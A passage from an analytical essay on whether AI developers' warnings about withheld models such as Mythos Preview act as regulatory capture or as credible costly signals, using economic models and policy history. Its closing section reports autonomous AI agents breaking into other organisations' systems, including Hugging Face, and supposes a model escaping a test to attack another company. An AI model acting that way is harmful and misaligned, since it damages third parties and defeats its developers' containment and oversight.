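3. The warning gives the developer a respectable reason to keep its weights and methods secret.
4. Rivals cannot train their own models on the answers of a model they cannot use.

### Who got Mythos Preview first

Anthropic named the eleven outside launch partners of Project Glasswing, so outsiders can check whom it favoured. The partners included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. A company that mainly wanted to hold back its competitors would be unlikely to have given them its best model.

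But the three companies also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services and have invested in Anthropic or agreed to, so they profit when it does well. OpenAI and Meta, which had no such ties, were not among the named partners. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, which limited what a competitor could gain from it.

Companies that compete with the partners have a better complaint, because any protection from competition went more to the partners than to Anthropic. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest security companies, had Mythos Preview in April, while a small security start-up could not get it. JPMorgan Chase could search its software for flaws with a tool that a regional bank could not buy.

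The lead from early access did not last long, because Anthropic widened access in June, August and October. A lead of a few months is worth much less to a business than a patent. The stronger objection is about safety, because the organisations that waited often had the fewest security staff.

Countries could be left out too. All eleven launch partners are based in the United States, and the organisations added in June came from just over 15 countries. Britain was better placed than most, since its AI Security Institute tested the model in April. Even so, by August the British government was studying how losing access to leading American models would harm the country, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). One worry was that British companies would be more exposed to AI-enabled attacks.

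A middle-sized country has few ways to protect itself. Britain points to a £500 million fund for its own AI industry, which might pay to train one or two leading models. The review began partly because the US government had barred foreigners from using Fable 5 in June, a decision that Anthropic opposed. Britain's dependence on American models would be a problem whoever controlled access.

### How a rule can hurt rivals

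Economists studying unfair competition used to concentrate on predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that a dominant firm may do better by making it more expensive for rivals to operate. The firm doesn't have to lose money first, and it can gain even if every rival survives. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the firm can charge more or sell more. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

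The strategy pays if it raises the firm's price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. If a new standard raises the price by $3 and the cost by $1, the firm earns $2 more on every unit it sells. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the price rises because each extra unit costs rivals more to supply. The gain shrinks if customers would rather go without than pay more.

Many AI safety rules impose fixed costs. Writing a safety plan, for example, costs a company roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't make each extra sale more expensive, so it helps a large firm mainly by driving small ones out of business or discouraging new ones from starting.

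Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Compliance cost | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit after the rule | $990 million | A loss of $5 million |

The small firm closes. If all its customers move to the large firm, which keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales, the large firm gains $20 million and ends up $10 million better off after subtracting the $10 million it spent. If only a fifth of them move there, it gains $4 million and ends up $6 million worse off. If the law exempts firms with revenue below $500 million, the small firm stays open and the large firm gains nothing from the $10 million. To use a rule this way, a developer therefore needs the rule to cover its small rivals and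 enough of their customers to switch to it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained how such rules get passed. He had reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s and expected industry to welcome his help in removing expensive ones, but some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed.

The name "bootleggers and Baptists" comes from laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competition for a day. Yandle's oldest example of a self-serving standard is from Magna Carta, in which London's weavers obtained a requirement that all cloth in the kingdom match London's dimensions. He added that regulators like simple rules that apply to everyone, because these are easier to enforce and leave less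 room for mistakes. Uniform rules are also the most likely to drive small firms out of business.

AI regulation has Baptists among its supporters. In September 2026 Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups asked the US Senate for binding safety standards, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They wrote that the government should set the standards because AI companies "cannot be trusted" to do it. These groups don't sell AI models and would gain nothing from the closure of a start-up.

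Yandle's theory is about why a law wins support, not whether it does any good. If closing bars on Sunday reduces drunken violence, it does so whether or not bootleggers lobbied for it.

### The Sacks accusation

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups. Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

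Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a California law that Anthropic had supported. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that it would be foolish for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

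"Exempt" is slightly too strong, because the law puts some lighter duties on smaller companies that train very large models. But the threshold is still good evidence against Sacks's charge, since it makes the strategy in the example above fail. The point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that are Anthropic's customers build products with Claude, while the ones it would want to exclude develop their own models.

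The exemption could also have been a way to avoid criticism, though small firms got the same protection whatever the motive. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes Amodei as saying of SB 53 that "we don’t want to stifle competition or even just be accused of stifling competition".

Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026. On a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is hearsay, and even if accurate, a boast about winning would be poor evidence of a plan to win through regulation.

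Sacks's more practical argument was that a federal AI agency would make developers queue for approval and hold the country back against China. A queue could keep competitors out, because a company with little cash can less easily afford to wait. Kahn replied that San Francisco has over 3,000 restaurants even though each must follow food safety rules. He conceded that chains probably find the rules easier to comply with than small owners do, but said the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulated markets can stay competitive, though opening a restaurant costs a tiny fraction of what training a leading model does.

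### What the companies asked for

For most of the past three years, most large developers did not want safety rules, which suggests that such rules would not reliably protect them from competitors.

| Company | SB 53, 2025 | Federal rules, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported | Opposed a ban on state laws in 2025; circulated its own draft bill in 2026 |
| OpenAI | Asked California not to add its own requirements | Wanted federal law to override state rules in 2025; asked for mandatory national rules in September 2026 |
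| Meta | Reportedly opposed it; called it "a positive step" once signed | Wanted federal law to override state rules in 2025; resisted federal reviews and a new regulator in 2026 |

In 2024 Meta and Google attacked SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill. *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (Local News Matters, 2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders did too, warning that its vague wording could "kill California tech". The founders evidently feared the cost, which gives Sacks's general worry some support. But Anthropic also objected to parts of the bill before cautiously supporting it, and the governor vetoed it.

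Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) lists OpenAI as having no public stance, while GovTech names OpenAI and Meta among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. They differ partly over what counts as opposition. OpenAI wrote to the governor urging California to align with federal and global frameworks, which would have left a state law with little effect. In the Assembly's official list of positions, the opposition came from trade groups, and Anthropic was the only frontier developer in support (California Assembly).

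SB 53 may still have suited Anthropic better than its rivals. Senator Wiener's office, which wrote the bill, said the bill turned companies' voluntary commitments into law to create "a level playing field". The law adds little cost for a company that already publishes a safety plan, but a rival that has skimped on safety must spend money to catch up. This raises rivals' costs in the sense Salop and Scheffman described, as does any safety law when some companies were careful before it passed.

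Anthropic's danger claim changed the policy debate. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a "remarkable shift" to the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, most noticeably among Trump administration officials who had been dismissing such risks. This supports the first half of the regulatory charge, that warnings can lead to rules. The second half, that the rules hurt rivals more, doesn't fit the first major restriction to follow, which in June shut down Anthropic's own two newest models and left its competitors free to sell theirs.

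In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which puts the heaviest duties on the largest developers. *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office, quotes no AI developers among the bill's supporters. OpenAI endorsed the bill's outside safety reviews in September (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). That month, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) also committed OpenAI to supporting state safety laws until Congress acted.

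OpenAI's position on regulation has changed a lot. Around 2023 it advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025 it joined Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in arguing that federal law should override state AI rules (Insurance Journal (2025)). In the same month as Lehane's post, Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that still wanted to override state rules. Licences are the kind of rule most likely to protect established companies, so OpenAI was probably the company most open to the charge of regulatory capture in 2023.

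In October 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill, which the company had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model, and the court would have to consider the harm to the developer. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise that part.

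Anthropic's proposal of lenient rules counts against the charge, because a company using fear to burden its rivals should have wanted strict ones. But the draft also suggests that Anthropic's interests shaped its safety policy, though in a different direction from the one Sacks described. Hashim attributes the leniency to Anthropic wanting protection from a government that had recently punished it.

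Meta has been more consistent. It was the last major US developer to hold out against federal reviews of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Meta has a commercial interest in that position too, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's support for regulation because Anthropic might profit should discount Meta's resistance for the same reason.

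### Secrecy about weights and methods

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons not to reveal the model's size and design, the computing power behind it, the training data or the training method. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 to the public, so it was withholding information about how the model was made rather than access to it.

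Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change. Senior employees rarely rank the two reasons so openly, and competition is the less flattering one.

Safety also explains less of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 than competition does, and competition explains every item on the list. A detailed training method could help a reckless laboratory build a similar model, but it is harder to see how knowing the number of weights would help a fraudster. A description of the training data would have helped outside researchers look for bias.

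Almost from the beginning, OpenAI expected to become more secretive. In January 2016, a month after its launch, Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder, that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the laboratory got closer to building AI. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, after Musk sued it.

Critics can reasonably point out that this plan came three years before GPT-2, so no test of a dangerous model had prompted it. But Sutskever's stated reason was safety. He feared that if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with enough computers. Because he was writing privately, the email is better evidence of what he believed than a press release would be. He also thought sharing research was the right policy for the time being because it helped OpenAI recruit, so openness had served OpenAI's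 interests too. He expected to give it up when circumstances changed.

The safety case for keeping weights private is stronger than the case for keeping methods private, because a developer cannot recall weights once they are released. Secrecy seems to have held competitors back only briefly, since the best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. The gap might have been smaller if the leading companies had published their methods, but nobody has measured by how much.

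### Answers that rivals could train on

A developer can improve a weak model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competing models this way, but some have evidently tried. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

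Withholding Mythos Preview also kept rivals from training their models on its answers, so Anthropic had a real commercial reason to do it. This reason is difficult to separate from the safety one, because answers that taught a rival's model to write exploits would also make that model dangerous. The rival could then publish the model's weights, and Anthropic's safeguards would not prevent its misuse.

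Anthropic gave up most of this advantage after nine weeks, when it released Fable 5 and relied instead on the model's filter against copying. The filter is also a clue to Anthropic's motive, because it protects the model's abilities in general, not just the dangerous ones. For example, stopping a rival from copying Fable 5's skill at writing business letters protects little besides Anthropic's revenue.

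### Rules that leave less room for suspicion

A rule can serve the company that proposes it and still be justified. Salop and Scheffman's own analysis allows for this, since customers may be better off at a higher price if they value the product more. People might, for example, pay extra for a model that an outsider has tested. Whether the rule is justified depends on how much harm it prevents, and whether a rule that was easier on competitors would prevent as much.

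Size thresholds are the simplest way to protect competitors, but they protect only the small ones. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, 130 times the threshold in SB 53. A company with revenue of $600 million would also be above the threshold, and the $10 million rule in the example would cost it 1.7% of its revenue, compared with about 0.015% for Anthropic. Duties that increase gradually with size would be fairer. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a new laboratory with rich investors could train a very capable model before selling anything.

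Another approach is to put the strictest duties on whoever has the most capable model, which would often be the company giving the warning. Amodei argued in August that Anthropic deliberately advocates this. It has called for more rigorous tests for the leading models than for those behind them, and would slow the leaders down without restraining companies that are catching up. This would burden Anthropic more than publishing a safety plan it had already written. The leading company would still have some advantage, because a rival that caught up would face the same limit. The leader might find it harder to extend its lead, but it would also be harder to overtake.

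The obvious remedy for gated access is to let someone other than the developer choose who gets the model. A bank would have less reason to suspect favouritism if a public body had selected the partners by published criteria. But a government can also favour some companies over others. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that, after the June export controls, Trahan complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model", with no law or process behind it.

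Companies would also try to influence whoever made the choice. In August Zuckerberg objected to a planned national AI regulator in a call with President Trump. He argued that its members should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). An outside body would need written criteria and a way for excluded companies to appeal. Otherwise, companies would compete for access by trying to influence who was appointed to it.

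## When withholding is a believable signal

A developer that gains publicity or favourable rules by calling its model dangerous has a reason to do so even when the model is harmless, so its words alone are weak evidence. Withholding the model may be better evidence, because the developer gives up money it could have earned by selling it. How convincing this is depends on whether a developer with a harmless model would have given up the same money.

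### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. When their interests differ, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The more similar their interests are, the more the receiver can learn.

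A simple case shows why. Suppose a model's danger can be anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer would like the public to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. The public can't take exact figures at face value, because a developer with a model at 0.5 would say 0.6. But the developer can still honestly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3:

- If the public hears "below 0.3", its best guess is the middle of that range, 0.15.
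- If it hears "above 0.3", its best guess is 0.65.
- A developer whose model is at exactly 0.3 wants the public to believe 0.4. This is equally far from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either message.
- Developers with safer models do better with the first message, and those with more dangerous models do better with the second.

If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the public could learn nothing from its messages. A phrase like "too dangerous to release" is similar to "above 0.3". The developer may be using it honestly, but it covers everything from moderate danger to catastrophe.

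Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides share some interests. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Cheap Talk*, a sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but nothing useful when one side's gain is always the other's loss. AI developers and the public are in between. They disagree about how much attention a new model deserves, but neither wants criminals to use it to shut down a hospital.

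*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which the speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. Many danger claims mix the two. Meta's mention of unspecified "misuse" of Voicebox was close to pure cheap talk. A test that outsiders can repeat is much closer to verifiable disclosure, as is a commitment hash that the company later opens.

### Costly signals

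In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an expensive act can be convincing when words are not. *Signaling Games* sets out his example, education. Employers cannot see an applicant's ability, but they can see a degree, which is easier for able people to earn.

Suppose each year of a four-year degree costs an able student the equivalent of $10,000 in money and effort, and costs a less able one $30,000. If graduates earn $80,000 more over their careers, the able student gains $40,000 by studying and the less able one would lose $40,000. Only able people enrol, so employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful. If a year cost everybody $10,000, everybody would enrol, and employers could learn nothing about ability from the degree.

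An expensive act is therefore convincing only if it would not be worthwhile for someone who was bluffing. Withholding a model can meet this test. Any developer that withholds a model loses sales, but only one whose model is dangerous avoids the lawsuits and scandals that might follow a release.

### Four kinds of cost

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied this idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), using four kinds of cost that the political scientist Kai Quek had identified in research on international threats. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes them by whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the final cost depends on what the sender does afterwards.

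| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | AI example from CSET | Example from withholding a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Anthropic's promise to report on Project Glasswing within 90 days |
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens next | Building test facilities | Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security groups |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens next | Continued checks on AI systems | Sales lost each month |
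| Reducible | Now, but it can recover some of the cost | More interpretable models | Safeguards that later make a public release possible |

Withholding is mainly an installment cost, meaning one the developer bears over time, so it is a less reliable signal than it first appears. Quek points out that a sender can sometimes stop incurring such a cost. A sender that can stop may also need to tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Anthropic stated a condition for general access to models like Mythos Preview, but it decided for itself when it had met that condition.

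The size of the cost matters too. Anthropic had no public model of the Mythos class for nine weeks. Its first, Fable 5, was earning about $5 billion a year in July, and nine weeks at that rate comes to about $0.9 billion. The true loss was probably smaller, because some of those customers would otherwise have bought Anthropic's older models. Even $0.9 billion was only about 2% of the company's annualised revenue in May. Anthropic may have expected to lose more, because it did not know in April how long the delay would last.

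Quek also ran experiments on how believable people found different signals. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more believable only when they were high, while reducible costs did so even when they were low. The experiments were about international politics, so they are only a rough guide to how people judge companies. They also measured what people believe, and people can believe a signal whose cost wouldn't deter a bluffer.

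In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money to prove its good intentions would not work well, because an aggressive country would gain even more from being trusted and so would spend just as much. Anthropic's $4 million donation has a similar weakness, because a company that wanted only publicity might consider it cheap advertising.

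### An illustration with invented numbers

Four amounts determine whether withholding is a believable signal:

- *R* is what the developer earns by releasing the model.
- *L* is the extra loss the developer expects from releasing it if it is dangerous, for example from lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban.
- *B* is the value of the publicity and policy benefits that a warning brings.
- *G* is what the developer earns from selected customers under gated access.

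Releasing a harmless model earns *R*, and releasing a dangerous one earns *R* − *L*. Withholding either earns *B* + *G*. If developers do whatever pays best, they withhold dangerous models and release harmless ones only when:

*R* − *L* < *B* + *G* < *R*

Suppose that *R* is 100, *L* is 80, *B* is 30 and *G* is 20. Withholding then earns 50, which is less than releasing a harmless model would earn but more than releasing a dangerous one would. Now suppose the developer is short of computing capacity. Serving the new model would take chips away from older models, and 60 of the 100 it earned would only replace lost sales of those models, so *R* falls to 40.

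| Model | Earned by releasing | Earned by withholding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 50 | Release |
| Dangerous | 20 | 50 | Withhold |
| Harmless, with a shortage | 40 | 50 | Withhold |
| Dangerous, with a shortage | −40 | 50 | Withhold |

Anyone who sees the developer withhold the model can conclude that it is dangerous, unless there is a shortage. In a shortage, the developer would withhold even a safe model.

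The developer profits from its warning in every row of the table, yet the warning is completely reliable when there is no shortage. Critics who show that a company gained from a danger claim therefore show only that *B* is above zero. Withholding would be worthless as a signal here only if the publicity and policy benefits exceeded 80.

Real developers also make mistakes, and outsiders rarely know these amounts. A listener has to estimate how often developers announce a danger when there is none. Suppose that 20% of models like the one in question are dangerous, and that developers announce the danger in 90% of those cases. If they also announce a danger for 30% of harmless models, an announcement raises the probability of danger from 20% to 43%:

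0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.43

If they do so for only 5% of harmless models, it rises to 82%:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.82

False alarms matter so much because most models in this example are harmless. If developers raised an alarm about every dangerous model but also about 30% of harmless ones, the probability that an alarm was correct would be only 45%.

### Whether Mythos Preview was too expensive to serve

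Ben Thompson described a shortage like the one in the illustration in a real argument about Mythos Preview, published the week after the announcement in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. A chip serving one customer cannot serve another, so the real cost of using it is what it could have earned elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, had told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40% if the company had given it all the new processors instead of using some for its own products.

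Thompson wrote that Anthropic was already short of capacity for its existing models, and customers were complaining that Claude had become worse. Offering Mythos Preview to flat-fee subscribers would have added to the shortage. He disliked Anthropic's "disaster-porn-as-marketing-tool" approach, but he didn't think the danger was imaginary. He supported using the model to repair software, and expected a later model to be a major threat even if this one was not.

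After the announcement, OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo boasting that it had been "rapidly and consistently" adding computing power and had outpaced Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Stratechery. The memo is weak evidence about why Anthropic withheld the model, because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors. A company can also be short of chips and worried about hackers at the same time.

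The AI blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, agreed about the shortage. He expected demand to overwhelm Anthropic's servers even at the high price it was charging partners, but he also thought a general release would have been unsafe. One test result he reports complicates the claim that the model was expensive. On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token but used 4.9 times fewer tokens, so the test cost about the same with either model. That is only one test, and the price is not what Anthropic paid to run the model. Even so, the shortage probably came more from the number of people who would want the model than from the cost of each task.

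The draft announcement that leaked in March is slight evidence in Anthropic's favor. It already warned about hacking, so the company did not invent the danger in response to OpenAI's memo. But Anthropic presumably knew its own capacity when it wrote the draft.

Anthropic's handling of the model is more informative. A chip shortage does not explain why it favoured organisations that maintain important software, or why it later blocked hacking requests to Fable 5. A company that was only short of chips would also have had little reason to give away capacity it could have sold.

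The timing of Fable 5's release is harder to interpret, because new safeguards, extra capacity and competition could all have affected it. In April thezvi thought Anthropic might keep Mythos restricted well after the danger to software had passed, especially if OpenAI did not release something similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that month, and Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview.

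Because of the shortage, Anthropic probably gave up less by withholding the model, so the decision is a weaker signal of danger. If a listener thought the shortage would have led Anthropic to withhold a harmless model half the time, the announcement should raise the probability of danger in the earlier example from 20% to only 31%. The outside tests of exploit-building are much better evidence, because their results do not depend on how many chips Anthropic had.

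### Claude in 2022, withheld without an announcement

A developer can also withhold a model without telling anyone. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) revealed that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The danger in this case was a faster race between developers, not what customers might do with Claude.

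Quiet withholding brings no publicity, and without gated access it brings no sales. In the illustration, *B* and *G* would both be zero, so even a developer with a dangerous model would do better to release it and earn 20. If only money mattered, a developer would quietly withhold a model only when the expected loss from releasing it exceeded everything it could earn. Quiet withholding is therefore stronger evidence of sincere concern than an announced refusal of the same length.

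CSET treats the delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it kept Claude private. Dario Amodei has said that the delay lost the company its lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That loss looks enormous now but may not have at the time, because nobody knew how many people would want a chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. If Anthropic expected little revenue from Claude in the spring, it would have expected waiting to be a small sacrifice.

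A sacrifice also can't convince anyone while it is secret. If the company reveals it later, the company gets some of the publicity after all, and outsiders have to trust its account of how good the model was and why it waited. Anthropic published its account in March 2023, as it began offering Claude to customers and a reputation for caution was useful.

Private promises are even less convincing. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises one critic's complaint that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier, and the critic says it never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. If the leaders did give this impression, it was a weak signal, because without a public commitment that outsiders could hold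 them to, the company could abandon the policy with little consequence.

Patell and Guest describe a related problem with governments, whose intentions can change when new leaders take over or existing ones gain more power. The same is true of companies. Anthropic's restraint in 2022, when it was a young company without a product, is only weak evidence of what it would do four years later with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

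### Warnings as evidence in court

Warnings can become expensive if people use them against the companies that gave them. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press).

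Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, and also relies on statements by company leaders. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". The court had not ruled on the allegations when Bot Mutiny published its report the day after the complaint.

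The suit is poor evidence that these earlier warnings were sincere. Altman could hardly have expected in 2015 that somebody would quote him in a lawsuit 11 years later, so he did not knowingly take that legal risk. Both remarks were also about AI in general. A claim that a particular model can break into web browsers might help a plaintiff more, because it could show that the company knew about a specific danger before releasing the model.

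Future warnings may be more believable if companies expect to answer for them in court. Suppose each warning brings an expected legal cost of 15, which reduces *B* from 30 to 15. Withholding then earns 35. Even during a shortage, a developer with a harmless model would earn more by releasing it for 40, so withholding would again distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

The same cost could also silence honest developers. A dangerous model with *R* at 100 and *L* at 55 would earn 45 on release. If a warning carried no legal risk, the developer would withhold the model and earn 50. With the legal cost, withholding earns only 35, so the developer releases the model and says as little as possible about the danger. A law that punished dangerous releases would work better than one that made warnings costly, because it would increase *L* and leave companies free to speak.

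Legal pressure can affect what companies do before any judge has ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, Florida asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until it had added safeguards.

Companies that agree to slow down together can also be sued. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by agreeing to slow down. The risk of a lawsuit makes a joint slowdown more costly and so, in one respect, a more believable signal of danger. But competitors can profit from an agreement not to compete, so self-interest explains a joint slowdown more easily than it explains one company's decision to fall behind.

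### The incentive to understate danger

Developers that want to sell a model have a reason to make it sound safe. In the illustration, if the developer of a dangerous model expects a loss of only 30, it earns 70 by releasing the model and 50 by withholding it. It will therefore release the model, and describing it as dangerous would only put off customers and attract regulators.

The expected loss can be that small even when the danger is great, because *L* counts only what the developer would lose. If fraudsters used a voice-cloning tool to steal $500 million and the victims couldn't tell which tool it was, its developer might never have to compensate them.

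thezvi believes that the leading developers play down dangers more often than they exaggerate them, compared with what they privately think. He allows for exceptions, particularly in recruiting and in the industry's early years. He gives no count of cases, so this is an informed opinion. His best argument is that a false claim about a model as closely watched as Mythos Preview would soon have come to light. This applies much less to a danger that a company never mentions, because outsiders may not know to look for it.

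In June, the US government banned foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which probably strengthened developers' incentive to play down danger. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered even foreign employees of American companies and security staff at international partners. To get the ban lifted, Anthropic had to argue that the danger was small. It had some evidence for this, but a company with weaker evidence would have had the same reason to say so.

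How reassuring silence is therefore depends on how often developers speak up about real dangers. In the earlier example, where 20% of models are dangerous and 5% of harmless ones cause false alarms, suppose that developers announce 90% of the dangerous models. Silence then lowers the probability of danger from 20% to about 3%. If they announce only 30% of them, silence lowers it only to about 16%:

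0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.16

Voice cloning is a real case in which a developer's willingness to release a tool was no sign that it was safe. The magician behind the fake Biden call used a tool that was openly on sale.

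## Models kept for internal use, and who may examine them

A developer that withholds a model usually goes on using it. Anthropic's staff worked with Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Mills reported that by November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Outsiders know even less about a model kept for internal use than about one under gated access, because no customers can describe it and there is often no announcement to check.

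### "If it is dangerous, why run it?"

A company seems to contradict itself when it calls a model too dangerous for the public but uses it every day. The company should switch the model off if it is dangerous, and could release it if it is safe enough to run.

This objection treats two different dangers as one. People may misuse a model, for example to break into a hospital's computers. A model may also do harm that nobody asked for, such as escaping from a test and attacking another company. Keeping a model inside the company prevents nearly all misuse, except by dishonest staff or thieves, because misuse depends on who gives the instructions. Misconduct by the model depends on how it behaves and what it can reach. Internal use gives it fewer places to misbehave, but also puts it close to the company's most sensitive systems, including the ones that train its successors.

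A developer can consistently withhold a model from the public and still use it internally if the danger is that outsiders would misuse it. If the model itself might act harmfully, the developer also needs strong containment for internal use.

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what other people might do with it, so it could keep using the model without contradicting itself. Internal use is much harder to defend for the unreleased models of November, because employees feared that nobody could control those models. Declining to sell such a model does not solve that problem. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

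The incidents of summer 2026 support the distinction. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the autonomous agent that broke into Hugging Face in July was OpenAI's. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible, so withholding them from the public had not protected Hugging Face.

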